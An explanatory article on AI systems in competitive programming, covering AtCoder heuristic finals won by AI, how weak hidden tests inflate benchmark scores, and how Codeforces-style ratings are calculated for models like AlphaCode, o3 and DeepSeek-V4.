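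Yoichi Iwata, who oversees AtCoder's heuristic contests, said that the agent had earlier tended to choose methods the setters expected and earn its rank by executing them well. This time its solution went beyond what they had in mind, although yosupo had also used large changes. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected it to be hard for language models because a good greedy method seemed to need insight from experiments. He didn't find that insight in the agent's logs. He judged that people were still better at the greedy part and that the agent had made up for its weakness there with an enormous amount of trial and error.

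The human contestants may have had AI help too. Until August 2026, AtCoder's rules broadly allowed generative AI in these contests, but did not let people use it to improve a solution repeatedly and automatically based on scores. ALE-Agent had special permission to do this. Its win is therefore good evidence that an automated loop with thousands of model calls can beat people who are allowed to consult a chatbot. It is weaker evidence of how the models compare with people when both get a few dozen attempts. The rule soon became impractical because, according to AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026), some ordinary chat services had begun to run such loops without being asked.

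Winning one contest also doesn't show that ALE-Agent is as good as the top human competitors. Its results across all its contests gave it a rating of 2592 after the win, which would rank 66th among active users. The twelve people in the 2026 final had ratings between 2904 and 3332. Some of the agent's results came from older versions, so its rating probably understates how good it was by December.

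### The 2026 final

Understanding AI reports that the organisers of the 2026 final chose a problem designed to help people succeed. The contest lasted two days instead of ten hours, and AtCoder accepted no submissions between 22:00 and 08:00, so nobody had to give up sleep for a better score. It is unclear whether OpenAI's system also had to stop working overnight.

Psyho said that OpenAI "completely demolished human competitors". He guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, but stressed that this was hard to predict.

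The field was strong and included yosupo and terry_u16, who lists himself as the 2025 runner-up, presumably in the official standings without the AI. But it did not include Psyho, the only person who had beaten OpenAI the year before. AtCoder's finalists held places 2 to 13 in the qualifying ranking, and first place was missing. Judging by Psyho's description of the result, he would probably have lost too.

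The result also casts doubt on people's ability to pick problems that are hard for AI. Nochide and the organisers of the final were all experts. He had expected his apple problem to be difficult for language models, and they had deliberately looked for a problem that favoured people, but an AI system won both times. However, neither contest used the one- or two-week format in which ALE-Agent had struggled, where people have time for far more than a dozen revisions.

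### How much is a 9.5% lead?

Psyho's margin of 157,596,833,503 points over OpenAI's program is harder to interpret than a margin of two problems in an algorithm contest. As a ratio, it is 9.5%. If OpenAI's program had been worse by the same proportion on every test, that would mean it needed 9.5% more operations. But an average doesn't show whether a program did very well on grids with few robots and badly on crowded ones.

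The ratio also depends on who else takes part, because every score is relative to the best result among the contestants. In the invented two-test contest below, A and B write the same programs whether or not C competes. The scores omit the factor of one billion.

| Program | Operations on test 1 | Operations on test 2 | Score without C | Score with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 300 | 1.67 | 1.17 |
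| B | 200 | 200 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| C | 50 | Fails | – | 1.00 |

A beats B until C enters. C's excellent result on the first test halves the value of A's lead there, which puts B ahead of A. With 2,000 tests and a gap of 9.5%, another entrant is unlikely to reverse the order but could easily widen or narrow the gap by a few points.

Even a plain count of operations is hard to interpret. If one program needs 120 operations and another needs 110, the second uses about 8% fewer. But if no program could do the task in fewer than 100, the second has eliminated half of the first program's unnecessary operations. In a heuristic contest nobody knows that minimum, so nobody can tell which description is fairer.

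Rank avoids these difficulties but depends on how close the contestants' scores are. Veličković and colleagues found that 60% of the winning team's score would have put a team in the top 10% at Hash Code in 2022 but would have beaten fewer than 30% of the teams in 2018. In the 2015 round, the winner scored 413 and the runner-up 405, a difference of 2%.

Psyho's "few more days" is a third kind of measure, and it depends on how fast people are still improving when the contest ends. On the self-driving cars problem, FunSearch more than tripled the score in the first two hours, and a much longer run then added under 5%. On one input of a traffic-light problem, two hours raised the score from 1,019,868 to 1,463,336, and further work raised it only 0.2% more, to 1,465,888. A lead of a few percent might therefore take a contestant ten minutes to close early on and several days near the end. If the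 lead comes from an idea that nobody else has had, extra days help only if someone else thinks of it.

The 2025 final, the first between humans and an AI, was closer by some of these measures than by others. Psyho had a comfortable 9.5% lead in score and finished one place ahead of OpenAI's model. The timing was very close, since the model had led for most of the day and he passed it only at the end. If AtCoder had made the contest somewhat shorter, the model would probably have won.

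## How reliable are the hidden tests?

In an algorithm contest, a program counts as a solution if it passes the hidden tests, but incorrect programs sometimes pass the official tests. The substitute tests that researchers write for their own benchmarks are often weaker, and many published AI scores depend on them instead of an official judge.

### How setters build tests

A test can contain 200,000 numbers, so the problem setter writes a generator, a small program that prints random inputs of a chosen size and type. The setter then runs the reference solution on each input to get the correct answer. Random inputs catch many careless mistakes but hardly ever hit special cases, so setters also add extreme inputs, such as the smallest and largest that the problem statement allows, or a list of identical numbers.

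Problem setters also write adversarial inputs, which target a particular wrong approach. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about trees, which are networks where every node except the root has exactly one parent. The task is to add up the distances from all nodes to the root. A naive program walks from each node up to the root. In a tree of 200,000 nodes, each attached to a random earlier one, the average walk is about 12 steps, so the program needs only about 2.4 million steps. But if the tree is one long chain, the program needs about 20 billion steps and exceeds the time limit. A random generator will practically never produce a chain, so the setter has to think of including one.

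Other adversarial inputs exploit a common shortcut. Many programs compare long strings by converting each one to a number, called a hash, and comparing the numbers. Two different strings can occasionally have the same hash. If there are a billion possible hashes, about 32,000 random strings give a fair chance of finding such a pair. Any program that computes hashes the same way will then treat the two strings as equal. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that uses this attack, among other methods. The hash attack applied to only about 0.4% of programs but broke all of them.

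The tests can also be wrong. Even the 2007 ICPC World Finals had a problem with an incorrect test, according to *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Suppose a task is to order jobs under rules like "A before B". If the rules form a circle, no valid order exists, so the setter's validator must reject any such input. Many different orders can be correct (ten jobs without any rules have 3,628,800), so the task also needs a checker to confirm that the order a program printed breaks no rule.

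On Codeforces, contestants improve the tests further by "hacking" programs that have passed the pretests, which means submitting inputs intended to make them fail. A hack succeeds if the input is valid, the reference solution handles it and the attacked program fails. Hackers read the program to find its weak point, while the problem setter had to guess in advance what people would get wrong. Codeforces normally adds successful hacks to the full set of tests, so a hack can also make other programs with the same bug fail. The dataset *Codehacks* (2025) collects these hacks for researchers who need stronger tests.

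### What acceptance proves

An accepted program may still fail on a valid input that nobody tried, and one such failure is enough to make it incorrect. Even a list of ten whole numbers between 1 and 100 can take 10^20 forms, far too many to test, so passing any feasible number of tests doesn't prove that a program is correct.

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) distinguishes two kinds of programs that pass the tests but shouldn't. A false positive is an incorrect program that the tests accept. A slow positive gives correct answers but is too inefficient for the stated limits, and passes because no test is large or demanding enough to expose this.

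Official judges sometimes accept programs that are wrong or too slow. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two programs that had passed all the official tests of the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO). Newly generated inputs showed that one was wrong and the other too slow. The paper also uses 1,046 programs from the Universal Online Judge, a Chinese contest site, that had passed its standard tests before a user's hack exposed a fault. *Codehacks* cites an earlier study in which additional random tests exposed wrongly accepted programs on 43.1% of the problems. A problem counted if it had even one such program, and a popular problem can have thousands of accepted programs, so 43.1% is not the share of accepted programs that were wrong.

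AI could help problem setters close such gaps in their tests. Given only the problem and the program, Claude Opus 4.8 found a valid breaking input for 67% of the 1,046 programs, and the best model Deng and colleagues tested reached 77%.

### Official judges and researchers' copies

Most organisers, though not USACO, keep their tests private. Codeforces truncates tests longer than about 400 characters, and AtCoder stopped publishing the tests for new contests in December 2024. Some researchers have sent their models' programs to the Codeforces judge instead, but *AetherCode* (2025) points out that Codeforces forbids automated access and limits how often anyone can submit.

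Most researchers therefore build their own copy of the judge. They take the public problem statements, write new inputs and run a known correct program to get the answers. In *When Elo Lies*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) did this for 260 Codeforces problems. Only 649 of their 13,691 tests were official samples, and a language model wrote the inputs for the rest. A language model also wrote the checkers, and the team dropped 111 problems because it couldn't verify the answers. A benchmark report that a model solved a Codeforces problem may mean only that the model's program passed tests like these.

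### AlphaCode's audit

AlphaCode, the system that placed about average on Codeforces in 2022, came with a dataset of contest problems called CodeContests. To check how reliable its tests were, Li and colleagues picked 50 problems that a small version of AlphaCode had apparently solved and examined one accepted program for each. They did the same for two older datasets, APPS and HumanEval.

| Dataset | Tests per problem | Wrong | Wrong or too slow |
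|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 8 | 30% | Not applicable |
| CodeContests, before improvements | 12 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, after improvements | 204 | 4% | 46% |

Li and colleagues first made new tests by slightly changing existing ones, such as by adding 1 to a number or swapping two letters. They kept a new test only if 30 correct programs all gave the same answer on it. They then removed problems that still had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, and problems whose tests all had the same answer, since a program could pass those by always printing that answer.

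False positives fell from 62% to 4%, but 46% of the accepted programs were still wrong or too slow. The copied tests had too few of the large inputs that expose slow programs, because an input of 400 characters can't contain 200,000 numbers, and changing a few characters doesn't make it much longer.

The percentages are rough because they come from only 50 programs per dataset. The 4% is two programs, which is consistent with a true rate of about 1% to 14%. Still, there are far too many slow positives to be explained by chance.

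AlphaCode's placing on Codeforces is unaffected, because the official judge tested those programs. Its other main result, solving 34.2% of held-out CodeContests problems with at most ten submissions each, depends on the copied tests and is probably too high. The audit can't show by how much, because it used a smaller model and up to a million attempts per problem.

### Later audits

The tests in CodeContests also reject correct programs, so a benchmark score based on them can be too low as well as too high. Wang and colleagues wrote validators for the dataset's problems and found that only 67.1% of its generated tests were valid. They then ran the tests on 1.72 million human submissions whose official verdicts they knew. On more than 4,000 of about 10,000 problems, the tests rejected nearly all the correct programs, either because of invalid inputs or because there was no checker for problems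 with several right answers. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) examined the smaller part of the dataset that researchers use for evaluation and found that the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected at least one program labelled correct.

For CodeContests+, Wang and colleagues had one language model write a generator of test inputs for each problem and another write a validator to check them. The generator had to cover special cases and large inputs, and the validator returned any invalid input with an explanation. With 25 tests per problem, a quarter as many as before, over 80% more problems had tests that reliably distinguished correct programs from incorrect ones.

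More random tests help surprisingly little, because they tend to catch the same bugs. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, approximate the chance that n tests catch a wrong program as

1 − (1 − p)^m, where m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here p is the average chance that one test catches the program, and r measures how strongly the tests overlap. If p is 20% and r is 0.1, 100 tests have an 87% chance of catching the program. A thousand tests raise this only to 89%, which is about the limit however many tests are added. In the paper's experiments on real contest problems, the share of wrong programs caught levelled off in the same way.

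In 2026 Shi and colleagues compared several sets of tests on 2,000 problems. They had a language model study wrong programs that had passed testing and write inputs that would make them fail, much as a human hacker would. The table shows the share of wrong programs that each set rejected.

| Tests | Problems with one right answer | Problems needing a checker |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 76% | 78% |
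| HardTests | 79% | 75% |
| CodeContests+ | 86% | 84% |
| CodeContests+ with hacks added | 96% | 96% |

The 96% is probably too high, because the hacks targeted known wrong programs from the same dataset. On other samples, *CodeContests-O* (2026) reports 82% for CodeContests, up to 89% for CodeContests+ and 91% for its own tests.

These percentages can't be compared directly with AlphaCode's 4%. Shi and colleagues measured the share of wrong programs, including slow ones, that the tests rejected. AlphaCode's 4% is the share of accepted programs that were wrong, which also depends on how good the model is. Suppose the tests accept every correct program and 20% of the wrong ones. If a weak model writes 100 correct programs and 900 wrong ones, the tests accept 280, of which 180 (64%) are wrong. If a strong model writes 900 correct programs and 100 wrong ones, the tests accept 920, of which 20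 (2%) are wrong.

The HardTests paper (He et al.) reports this pattern in an evaluation of its own dataset. Of the programs that passed CodeContests-style tests on the hardest problems, only 11% of those by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model, and 58% of those by GPT-4o were correct. With the HardTests tests, which include inputs designed to break naive programs, the figures rose to 56% and 82%.

Better tests change the scores of strong models only slightly. When Shi and colleagues added their hacks to the tests, the scores of five models fell by between 1.7 and 3.5 percentage points, with DeepSeek V3.2 going from 83.3% to 81.6%. The changes reversed the order of GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 3.0 Flash, which had close scores.

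### Why many attempts make weak tests worse

Those scores allowed each model one attempt per problem. With many attempts, a small weakness in the tests matters much more. Suppose a model can't solve a problem, but each wrong program it writes has a probability q of passing the tests. If it submits k independent programs, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − q)^k

If q, the chance that a wrong program passes the hidden tests, is 2%, then the chance that at least one wrong program passes is 18% with ten programs and 64% with fifty, the number of submissions the IOI allows per task. With a thousand programs, it is practically certain. The million attempts per problem in AlphaCode's audit help explain why so many of the "solved" problems weren't solved.

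The formula assumes that the programs fail independently. If all fifty contain the same mistake, they all pass or all fail, and the chance stays at 2%. Real programs by one model fall somewhere between these two cases.

Repeated guessing at the official tests is a much smaller worry for some of the live results. At the 2025 ICPC World Finals, the official judge accepted OpenAI's first submission on eleven of the twelve problems, so guessing can't explain those. The risk is far greater in benchmarks that let a model submit hundreds of programs to a copied judge.

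### GrandCode's own tests

Like the researchers, an AI system in a live contest must test its programs without seeing the official tests. Li and colleagues measured how well their system, GrandCode, does this on 50 Codeforces problems. On 42 of them, programs that passed a basic set of self-written tests also passed the official judge.

Two additions raised this to 48 of 50 problems. GrandCode ran several candidate programs on the same input and kept the input if their answers differed, since this usually means at least one is wrong. It also had its test-writing model look for inputs that would break each program. The last two problems required feedback from rejected submissions, so 48 is the better measure of its self-written tests.

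Large inputs are the hardest to find correct answers for, because GrandCode's only trustworthy source of answers is a brute-force program, which takes too long on them. If the official judge rejects a faster program with "time limit exceeded", GrandCode can use that program to produce the missing answers. This is risky, because a program that is too slow may also be wrong.

### Do tests for human mistakes catch machine mistakes?

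Problem setters mostly design tests to catch human mistakes, and language models may make different ones. A study by He and colleagues found that 30.0% of the wrong programs by three language models failed because they were too slow, compared with 14.9% of the wrong programs by people. Tests with few large inputs will therefore tend to miss a larger share of the models' wrong programs than of people's. The models were GPT-4o and two small Qwen models, and newer models may make this mistake less often.

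Ma and colleagues found that human errors are much more varied than those of language models, and that tests written by language models often miss human bugs. Tests from experienced setters seem to work better on machine-written programs too. Ma and colleagues took programs by language models that had passed the tests of LiveCodeBench, a popular benchmark, and submitted them to the official judge of the website LeetCode, which found errors in 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones.

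For *AetherCode*, 67 experienced competitors wrote tests to break a large collection of wrong programs, and the finished tests rejected all of them. But people had written those programs, so this result doesn't show how well the tests would catch new mistakes made by a machine.

None of these studies measures whether official tests miss more machine mistakes than human ones. He, Ma and their colleagues treated the official verdict as the truth, so a faulty program that passed the official tests would have counted as correct. To find such programs, people or other AI systems would have to look for inputs that make the AI systems' accepted programs fail, as Codeforces contestants do when they "hack" one another's solutions.

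## How is a rating worked out for a system that never entered the contest?

In 2025 OpenAI gave its o3 model a Codeforces rating of 2724, based on twelve contests the model had never entered. The company used simulated participation to place the model in the original standings, then converted those places into a rating. Most published ratings of AI systems are calculated this way. The developers' assumptions about speed, failed attempts and the choice of contests usually affect the rating more than the conversion, which is a short calculation.

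### From ratings to an expected place

Codeforces uses a version of the Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. MikeMirzayanov (2015), in *Open Codeforces Rating System*, bases everything on the chance that one contestant finishes ahead of another. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, the chance that A finishes ahead is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The formula uses only the difference between two contestants' ratings. If the ratings are equal, each contestant has a 50% chance of finishing ahead of the other. A lead of 200 points raises the chance to 76%, and a lead of 400 raises it to 91%. The formula is a reasonable assumption about how people perform. The Codeforces user WasylF compared it with the results of Rounds 200 to 350, thought the fit looked good, and then tried to improve on it.

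In a contest with many people, a contestant's expected place is 1 plus the chances that each of the others finishes ahead. For a contestant rated r against n people rated R_1 to R_n,

expected place = 1 + Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((r − R_i)/400))

Suppose a system rated 2400 competes against five people rated 3000, 2700, 2400, 2100 and 1800. Their individual chances of finishing ahead of it add up to 2.5, so its expected place is 3.5.

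### From a place back to a rating

A performance rating reverses this calculation. It is the rating r for which the known place would have been the expected one. A higher r always means a better expected place, so a computer can find r by binary search, repeatedly trying the middle of a range and discarding the half that can't contain the answer.

If the system comes third in the field above, two people finished ahead of it, so the five chances must add up to 2. That happens at a rating of about 2554. If it comes fourth, the chances must add up to 3, and the rating is about 2246.

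| Human's rating | Chance of beating a system rated 2554 | Chance of beating a system rated 2246 |
|---|---|---|
| 3000 | 93% | 99% |
| 2700 | 70% | 93% |
| 2400 | 29% | 71% |
| 2100 | 7% | 30% |
| 1800 | 1% | 7% |
| Sum of the chances | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Expected place | 3 | 4 |

One place changes the rating by 308 points here because the field is tiny, but by only a fraction of a point in the middle of a Codeforces round with thousands of people.

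### The added 1

Papers disagree about whether to subtract 1 from the system's place. *Solvita* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) subtracts 1 and sets the result equal to the sum of the chances, as in the example above. *CODEELO* (Quan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sets the place itself equal to the sum, and *When Elo Lies* (Zheng and colleagues) copies that version, which gives third place in the example a rating of 2246 instead of 2554.

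Codeforces' own posts add 1 when calculating a contestant's expected place. The formula in the first English version of MikeMirzayanov's post left out the 1, but he added it within a week, and the text explains that places are counted from 1. His examples confirm the rule. Before one round in 2015, the top contestant, tourist, had a rating of 3503 and an expected place of about 1.7. Without the 1, it would have been 0.7, which is impossible because no place is better than first. A reader gives the same rule in the comments under MikeMirzayanov's older post on ratings.

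The mistake matters only near the top of the standings. For a system rated far above almost everyone else, the sum of the chances falls by a factor of ten for every 400 points. Leaving out the 1 then lowers the rating for a second place by 400 × log₁₀(2/1), or about 120 points, and for a tenth place by 400 × log₁₀(10/9), or about 18. Quan and colleagues' best model scored 1578, where one place makes practically no difference. For ratings above 3000, the choice of formula can matter. (First place is a special case, because with the correct formula no finite rating makes the sum zero.)

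### Performance ratings and account ratings

After each contest, Codeforces moves a person's rating only part of the way to their performance rating for that contest. It takes the geometric mean of the person's expected and actual places, finds the rating R that would have made this mean their expected place, and moves the old rating halfway to R.

Suppose a contestant rated 2400 comes third against the same five people. The expected place was 3.5, and the geometric mean of the expected and actual places is √(3.5 × 3), or about 3.24. This corresponds to R = 2480, so the rating rises by half the difference, 40 points, to 2440. That is only about a quarter of the way to the performance rating of 2554. Codeforces then makes small adjustments to everyone's rating to prevent inflation.

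An account rating depends on a long history of contests and changes slowly. For AI systems, most researchers calculate a separate performance rating for each contest and take the average, or fit a single rating to all the contests together. The AlphaCode team simulated an account instead.

### AlphaCode's simulated clock

AlphaCode's rating of 1238 came from ten Codeforces contests in December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants. Li and colleagues sent its programs to the official judge after the contests had ended, so they had to decide when AlphaCode would have submitted them. They assumed that thousands of chips would generate programs throughout a two-hour contest. For each problem, AlphaCode would submit one program by minute 14, five more by minute 62 and up to four more by minute 110, or earlier if it had already found enough promising candidates.

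With this timetable, an average of 54.3% of participants finished ahead of AlphaCode. The team also calculated the average with the smallest possible time penalties (48.4%) and the largest (77.2%). In one contest, the figure ranged from 46.3% to 95.7% depending on the assumed time penalties. The 54.3% average is close to the favourable end, which the team defended by arguing that both people and AlphaCode tend to submit early, especially on easy problems.

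Luck also affected the result. The team ran the evaluation three times, and the average placings were 60.3%, 50.8% and 51.9%. The second and third runs reused the first run's programs in a different order, with new test inputs for choosing among them, so a completely new run could have differed more. AlphaCode also had a slight advantage on about five of the problems it solved, which accept several answers. The team had replaced the sample outputs for these problems with those that human solutions most often print, which made promising programs easier to recognise.

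The team turned the places into a rating by imagining an account that entered the ten contests in order and updating its rating after each one. The team's version of the Codeforces calculation reproduced real contestants' ratings to within 15 points. The starting value probably had little influence. If each contest removes a quarter of the remaining error, 0.75^10, or about 6%, of the initial error is left after ten contests.

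AlphaCode's rating of 1238 was higher than those of 72% of users who had competed in the previous six months, but it beat only about 46% of the participants in an average contest. The team attributes the difference to stronger people competing more often, which makes them a larger share of a typical contest than of the list of active users. A system rated "better than 72%" of users can therefore finish in the bottom half of a typical contest.

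### AlphaCode 2's percentile

Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) gives a percentile but no rating. AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of the 77 problems in 12 contests with at most ten attempts per problem, and the team estimated that it did better than 85% of participants. The team assumed that the system worked through the problems in order of difficulty and finished the last one after two hours. According to the report, this put AlphaCode 2 between the Codeforces ranks Expert and Candidate Master, which meet at a rating of 1900.

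A Codeforces user, Chilli, found the accounts that AlphaCode 2 had used and reconstructed its results from the public submissions. For 11 of the 12 contests, Chilli looked up which problems the system had solved, counted its failed attempts, applied the report's assumption about time and compared the scores with the standings. The resulting ratings averaged about 1630. Expert starts at 1600, so this estimate puts AlphaCode 2 near the bottom of that rank instead of the top.

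Chilli also questioned the choice of contests. Eleven of the twelve were Division 2 rounds, which the strongest contestants don't enter for a rating. The team skipped some contests in the period without explanation and included one that Codeforces declared unrated halfway through, after which many people probably stopped trying.

In Round 880, AlphaCode 2's performance rating was 2196, although people rated as low as 1640 solved the same problems. Its score was higher mainly because it solved them sooner. An estimate that assumes instant answers can therefore give a system a very high rating for solving problems that many ordinary contestants also solve.

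### o3 and the median human's speed

OpenAI tried to reduce this advantage for o3. Its report, *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), covers 12 contests from December 2023 to August 2024, all with problems from Division 1. For each problem o3 solved, OpenAI ignored the model's speed and gave it the median score of the people who solved that problem after the same number of failed attempts.

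For a 1,000-point problem in a two-hour round, the standard scoring formula gives 992 points to a program accepted after two minutes. If the median person who solved the problem on the first attempt took 30 minutes, o3 would get 880. OpenAI says the model's real speed on a very large computer cluster would have produced a higher rating, so the estimate is cautious on this point.

OpenAI allowed o3 more attempts than human contestants effectively get. The model could submit ten programs per problem to the full set of tests, and the problem counted as solved if any of them passed. Human contestants usually see only the pretest results during a round, so they can't replace a program that later fails the full tests.

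OpenAI argues that this makes little difference, because pretests in Division 1 are usually strong and o3 rarely needed many attempts. Its list of results supports the second point. Of the 102 problems, o3 solved 73, and its first program passed on 62 of those, though one problem took nine programs.

OpenAI then looked for the rating that made o3's results against all the human contestants most likely. Let p_i be the chance that person i finishes ahead of o3. For a single contest, the likelihood is the product of p_i for everyone who did finish ahead and 1 − p_i for everyone who didn't. It is highest when

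Σ p_i = the number of people who finished ahead

which is the performance-rating formula from before, with the 1 included. With several contests, a joint fit finds one rating that suits all of them as well as possible. OpenAI gave each contest the same weight, so that those with more participants didn't dominate.

The company checked the method on people, and it recovered their known ratings. It also left out one contest because an interactive problem, in which the program exchanges messages with the judge, was inconvenient to grade. Interactive problems can be a weak point for language models. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which used 40 contests and up to eight submissions per problem, lists them among its model's weaknesses. But leaving out one of thirteen contests probably didn't change o3's rating much.

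### CodeElo and the number of contests

Quan and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team, created CodeElo to rate many models in the same way. They took 387 problems from 54 contests held between May and November 2024 and had a bot submit the models' programs to the official Codeforces judge. Each model had eight attempts per problem. The team left out the Division 1 contests because most models couldn't solve even the easiest problems there.

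CodeElo makes the opposite assumption about time from OpenAI. Because models answer much faster than people, it treats every program as if it had been submitted in the first minute and deducts points only for failed attempts. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rating, 1578, followed by Alibaba's own QwQ-32B-Preview at 1261. Most of the other models were rated below 700.

For most models, the standard deviation of ratings across contests was between 300 and 500 points, since solving one more problem could greatly raise a model's rating for that contest. Averaging over 54 contests reduced the uncertainty to about 50 points. The uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of contests, so if o3's results varied as much, its 12 contests would leave a standard error of roughly 90 to 140 points. A stronger model may vary less, because it solves more problems in each contest and depends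 less on any single problem.

### Ratings without any standings

Another method doesn't use human standings. Codeforces gives every problem a difficulty rating, set so that a contestant with the same rating has a 50% chance of solving it during the contest. A model then "plays" against problems instead of people. If its rating is R and the problem's is d, its chance of solving the problem is

1 / (1 + 10^((d − R)/400))

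*Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* (2026) uses this formula. In the simplest version, the best estimate is the rating at which the expected number of solved problems equals the actual number. If a model solves two of three problems rated 2000, 2400 and 2800, its estimated rating is about 2613.

This method needs no assumption about speed or the order of submissions, but it doesn't account for which problems the model solved. In the example, solving the two hardest gives the same rating as solving the two easiest, and a careless mistake on an easy problem lowers the rating as much as failing a very hard one. A model that solves everything has no finite rating, just like a system that comes first in a contest. The paper uses a Bayesian version, which combines the results with a prior assumption about plausible ratings. This keeps the rating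 finite, but the assumption can strongly influence the rating of a very strong model.

### How much the choices can change a rating

In *When Elo Lies*, Zheng and colleagues tested five models, including DeepSeek v3.1, Kimi K2 and OpenAI's o4-mini, on the same problems under different conditions. The problems came from eight contests, two from each division.

A model's rating can depend on the order in which its programs reach the judge. If a model writes ten programs and one is correct, anywhere from zero to nine failures may come before the correct one, which can change the contest score by up to 450 points in a standard Codeforces round. When the order was varied, the largest effect on a rating was 394 points, for Qwen3 235B in a Division 2 round. The average effect was much smaller. For DeepSeek v3.1, it rose from 17 points with three programs per problem to 70 points with nine. An evaluator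 can largely remove this problem by averaging over many random orders.

The choice of contests had a larger effect. DeepSeek v3.1 scored 2070 in Division 2 and 948 in Division 4, a difference of 1,122 points. Kimi K2 scored about 2389 in Division 1 and 1501 in Division 4. Each of these figures comes from only two contests, so some of the difference is due to chance.

Easier contests can produce higher ratings. In CodeElo, o1-mini averaged 1197 in rounds for Divisions 1 and 2 combined, 1541 in Division 2, 1906 in Division 3 and 1792 in Division 4. Quan and colleagues suggest that a model tends to do best in contests that match its level. A developer could therefore raise a model's rating considerably just by choosing which division to test it in.

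Repeating the test also changed the results. MiniMax-M2 averaged 1832 over the eight contests in its first run, 1503 in its second and 1483 in its third, a range of 349 points. Kimi K2 varied far less, from 1919 to 1948. The most extreme case was a single Division 1 contest in which DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem in one run and none in another, which gave it two ratings 1348 points apart.

Published ratings can differ by similar amounts. Zheng and colleagues note that DeepSeek's R1 model was rated 2029 when it came out, while a later report rated the same version 1530. They don't establish what caused the 499-point difference, but any of the factors they tested could have contributed.

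These figures are the largest values from a small study, so they don't mean that every published rating could be wrong by hundreds of points. An average over dozens of contests, several runs and random submission orders would be much more stable. But comparing two companies' ratings gives weak evidence unless both used the same contests and rules.

### Recent ratings

The Chinese company DeepSeek describes a fairly careful method in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It used the 114 problems from 14 Division 1 contests held from May to November 2025. The model wrote 32 programs for each problem, and the evaluators picked ten at random and shuffled them. As with o3, the model's score for a solved problem was the median score of people with the same number of failures. DeepSeek calculated the expected rating for each contest over all possible draws and orders, so that the result didn't depend on the luck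 of a single sequence, and then averaged the 14 ratings.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached a rating of 3206 at its highest reasoning setting, which would place it 23rd among people on Codeforces. It scored 2919 at the next setting down. DeepSeek also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which scored 3168, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 3052. The 38-point gap between DeepSeek's model and OpenAI's is too small to show which is better, even though testing both on the same contests makes the comparison more precise. The ratings are also weaker evidence because DeepSeek relied on its own experts' tests instead of the official judge.

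In February 2026 Google's announcement *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reported a still higher rating of 3455 for the model of that name. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026), the model had a single attempt at each of 222 problems from Codeforces contests between April and October 2025. The test included only problems rated above 1500 by Clist, a website that tracks programming contests. The document doesn't give the formula for the rating or explain how it accounted for time. Since Google selected the problems by difficulty, it may have fitted the rating to the problems' difficulty instead of the human standings.

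One attempt per problem is stricter than the ten that o3 and DeepSeek-V4 had. Leaving out the easy problems may have helped the model a little, because it couldn't lose points through careless mistakes on them.

Ratings are more informative when a company compares several models using the same method. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think for complex science and engineering*, Google's table listed Gemini 3 Pro at 2512 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 2352. Google calculated the Claude rating itself. Deep Think's lead of more than 900 points over both is too large to dismiss as noise, although the models may have used very different amounts of computing power.

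| System | Rating | Contests or problems | Attempts per problem | Treatment of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode (2022) | 1238 | 10 contests | 10 | Simulated timetable |
| AlphaCode 2 (2023) | None published; about 1630 according to Chilli | 12 contests (Chilli used 11) | 10 | Problems spread over two hours |
| o1-mini in CodeElo (2025) | 1578 | 54 contests, none from Division 1 | 8 | No time penalty |
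| o3 (2025) | 2724 | 12 contests | 10 | Median human score |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (2026) | 3455 | 222 problems rated above 1500 | 1 | Not stated |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 3206 | 14 Division 1 contests | 10 | Median human score |

The rise from 1238 to more than 3000 in about four years is far larger than any of the methods' known errors. Smaller differences are harder to interpret. Google rated Gemini 3 Pro at 2512, and some months later DeepSeek rated its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 3052. Part of that 540-point rise is probably a real improvement, but the two companies used different problems, attempt limits and possibly formulas, so the ratings alone can't show how much. The methods in the table match most closely for o3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because DeepSeek adopted OpenAI's rule on time and also allowed ten attempts. But OpenAI used a learned ranking to choose o3's ten programs,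 while DeepSeek chose its ten at random.

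## Does a top rating or a first place mean better than every human?

Ratings predict how often one contestant finishes ahead of another, and even the highest-rated contestant in the world can still lose. A first place shows only that a system beat the people who entered that contest, on that day and under those rules.

### What a lead in rating predicts

On Codeforces, a 200-point favourite still finishes behind in roughly one contest in four, and a 400-point favourite in one in eleven.

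Around May 2026, the top ten on Codeforces ranged from Benq, rated 3792, to Um_nik, rated 3376. Google's rating of 3455 for Gemini 3 Deep Think would have put it eighth. If that rating is right, the model would finish ahead of tourist (3428) in 54% of contests and ahead of Benq in 13%.

A system can have a higher rating than every human and still finish behind at least one of them in most contests, because coming first is much harder than beating any one rival. The Codeforces formula covers only pairs of contestants. A standard extension, which gives the same chances for pairs, assumes that a contestant's chance of winning the whole contest is proportional to 10^(R/400), where R is their rating. Under that assumption, Benq would win about a third of contests among just these ten people. An eleventh entrant would need a rating of about 3980 to win half the contests and about 4500 to win 95%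 of them.

### The top of the human scale

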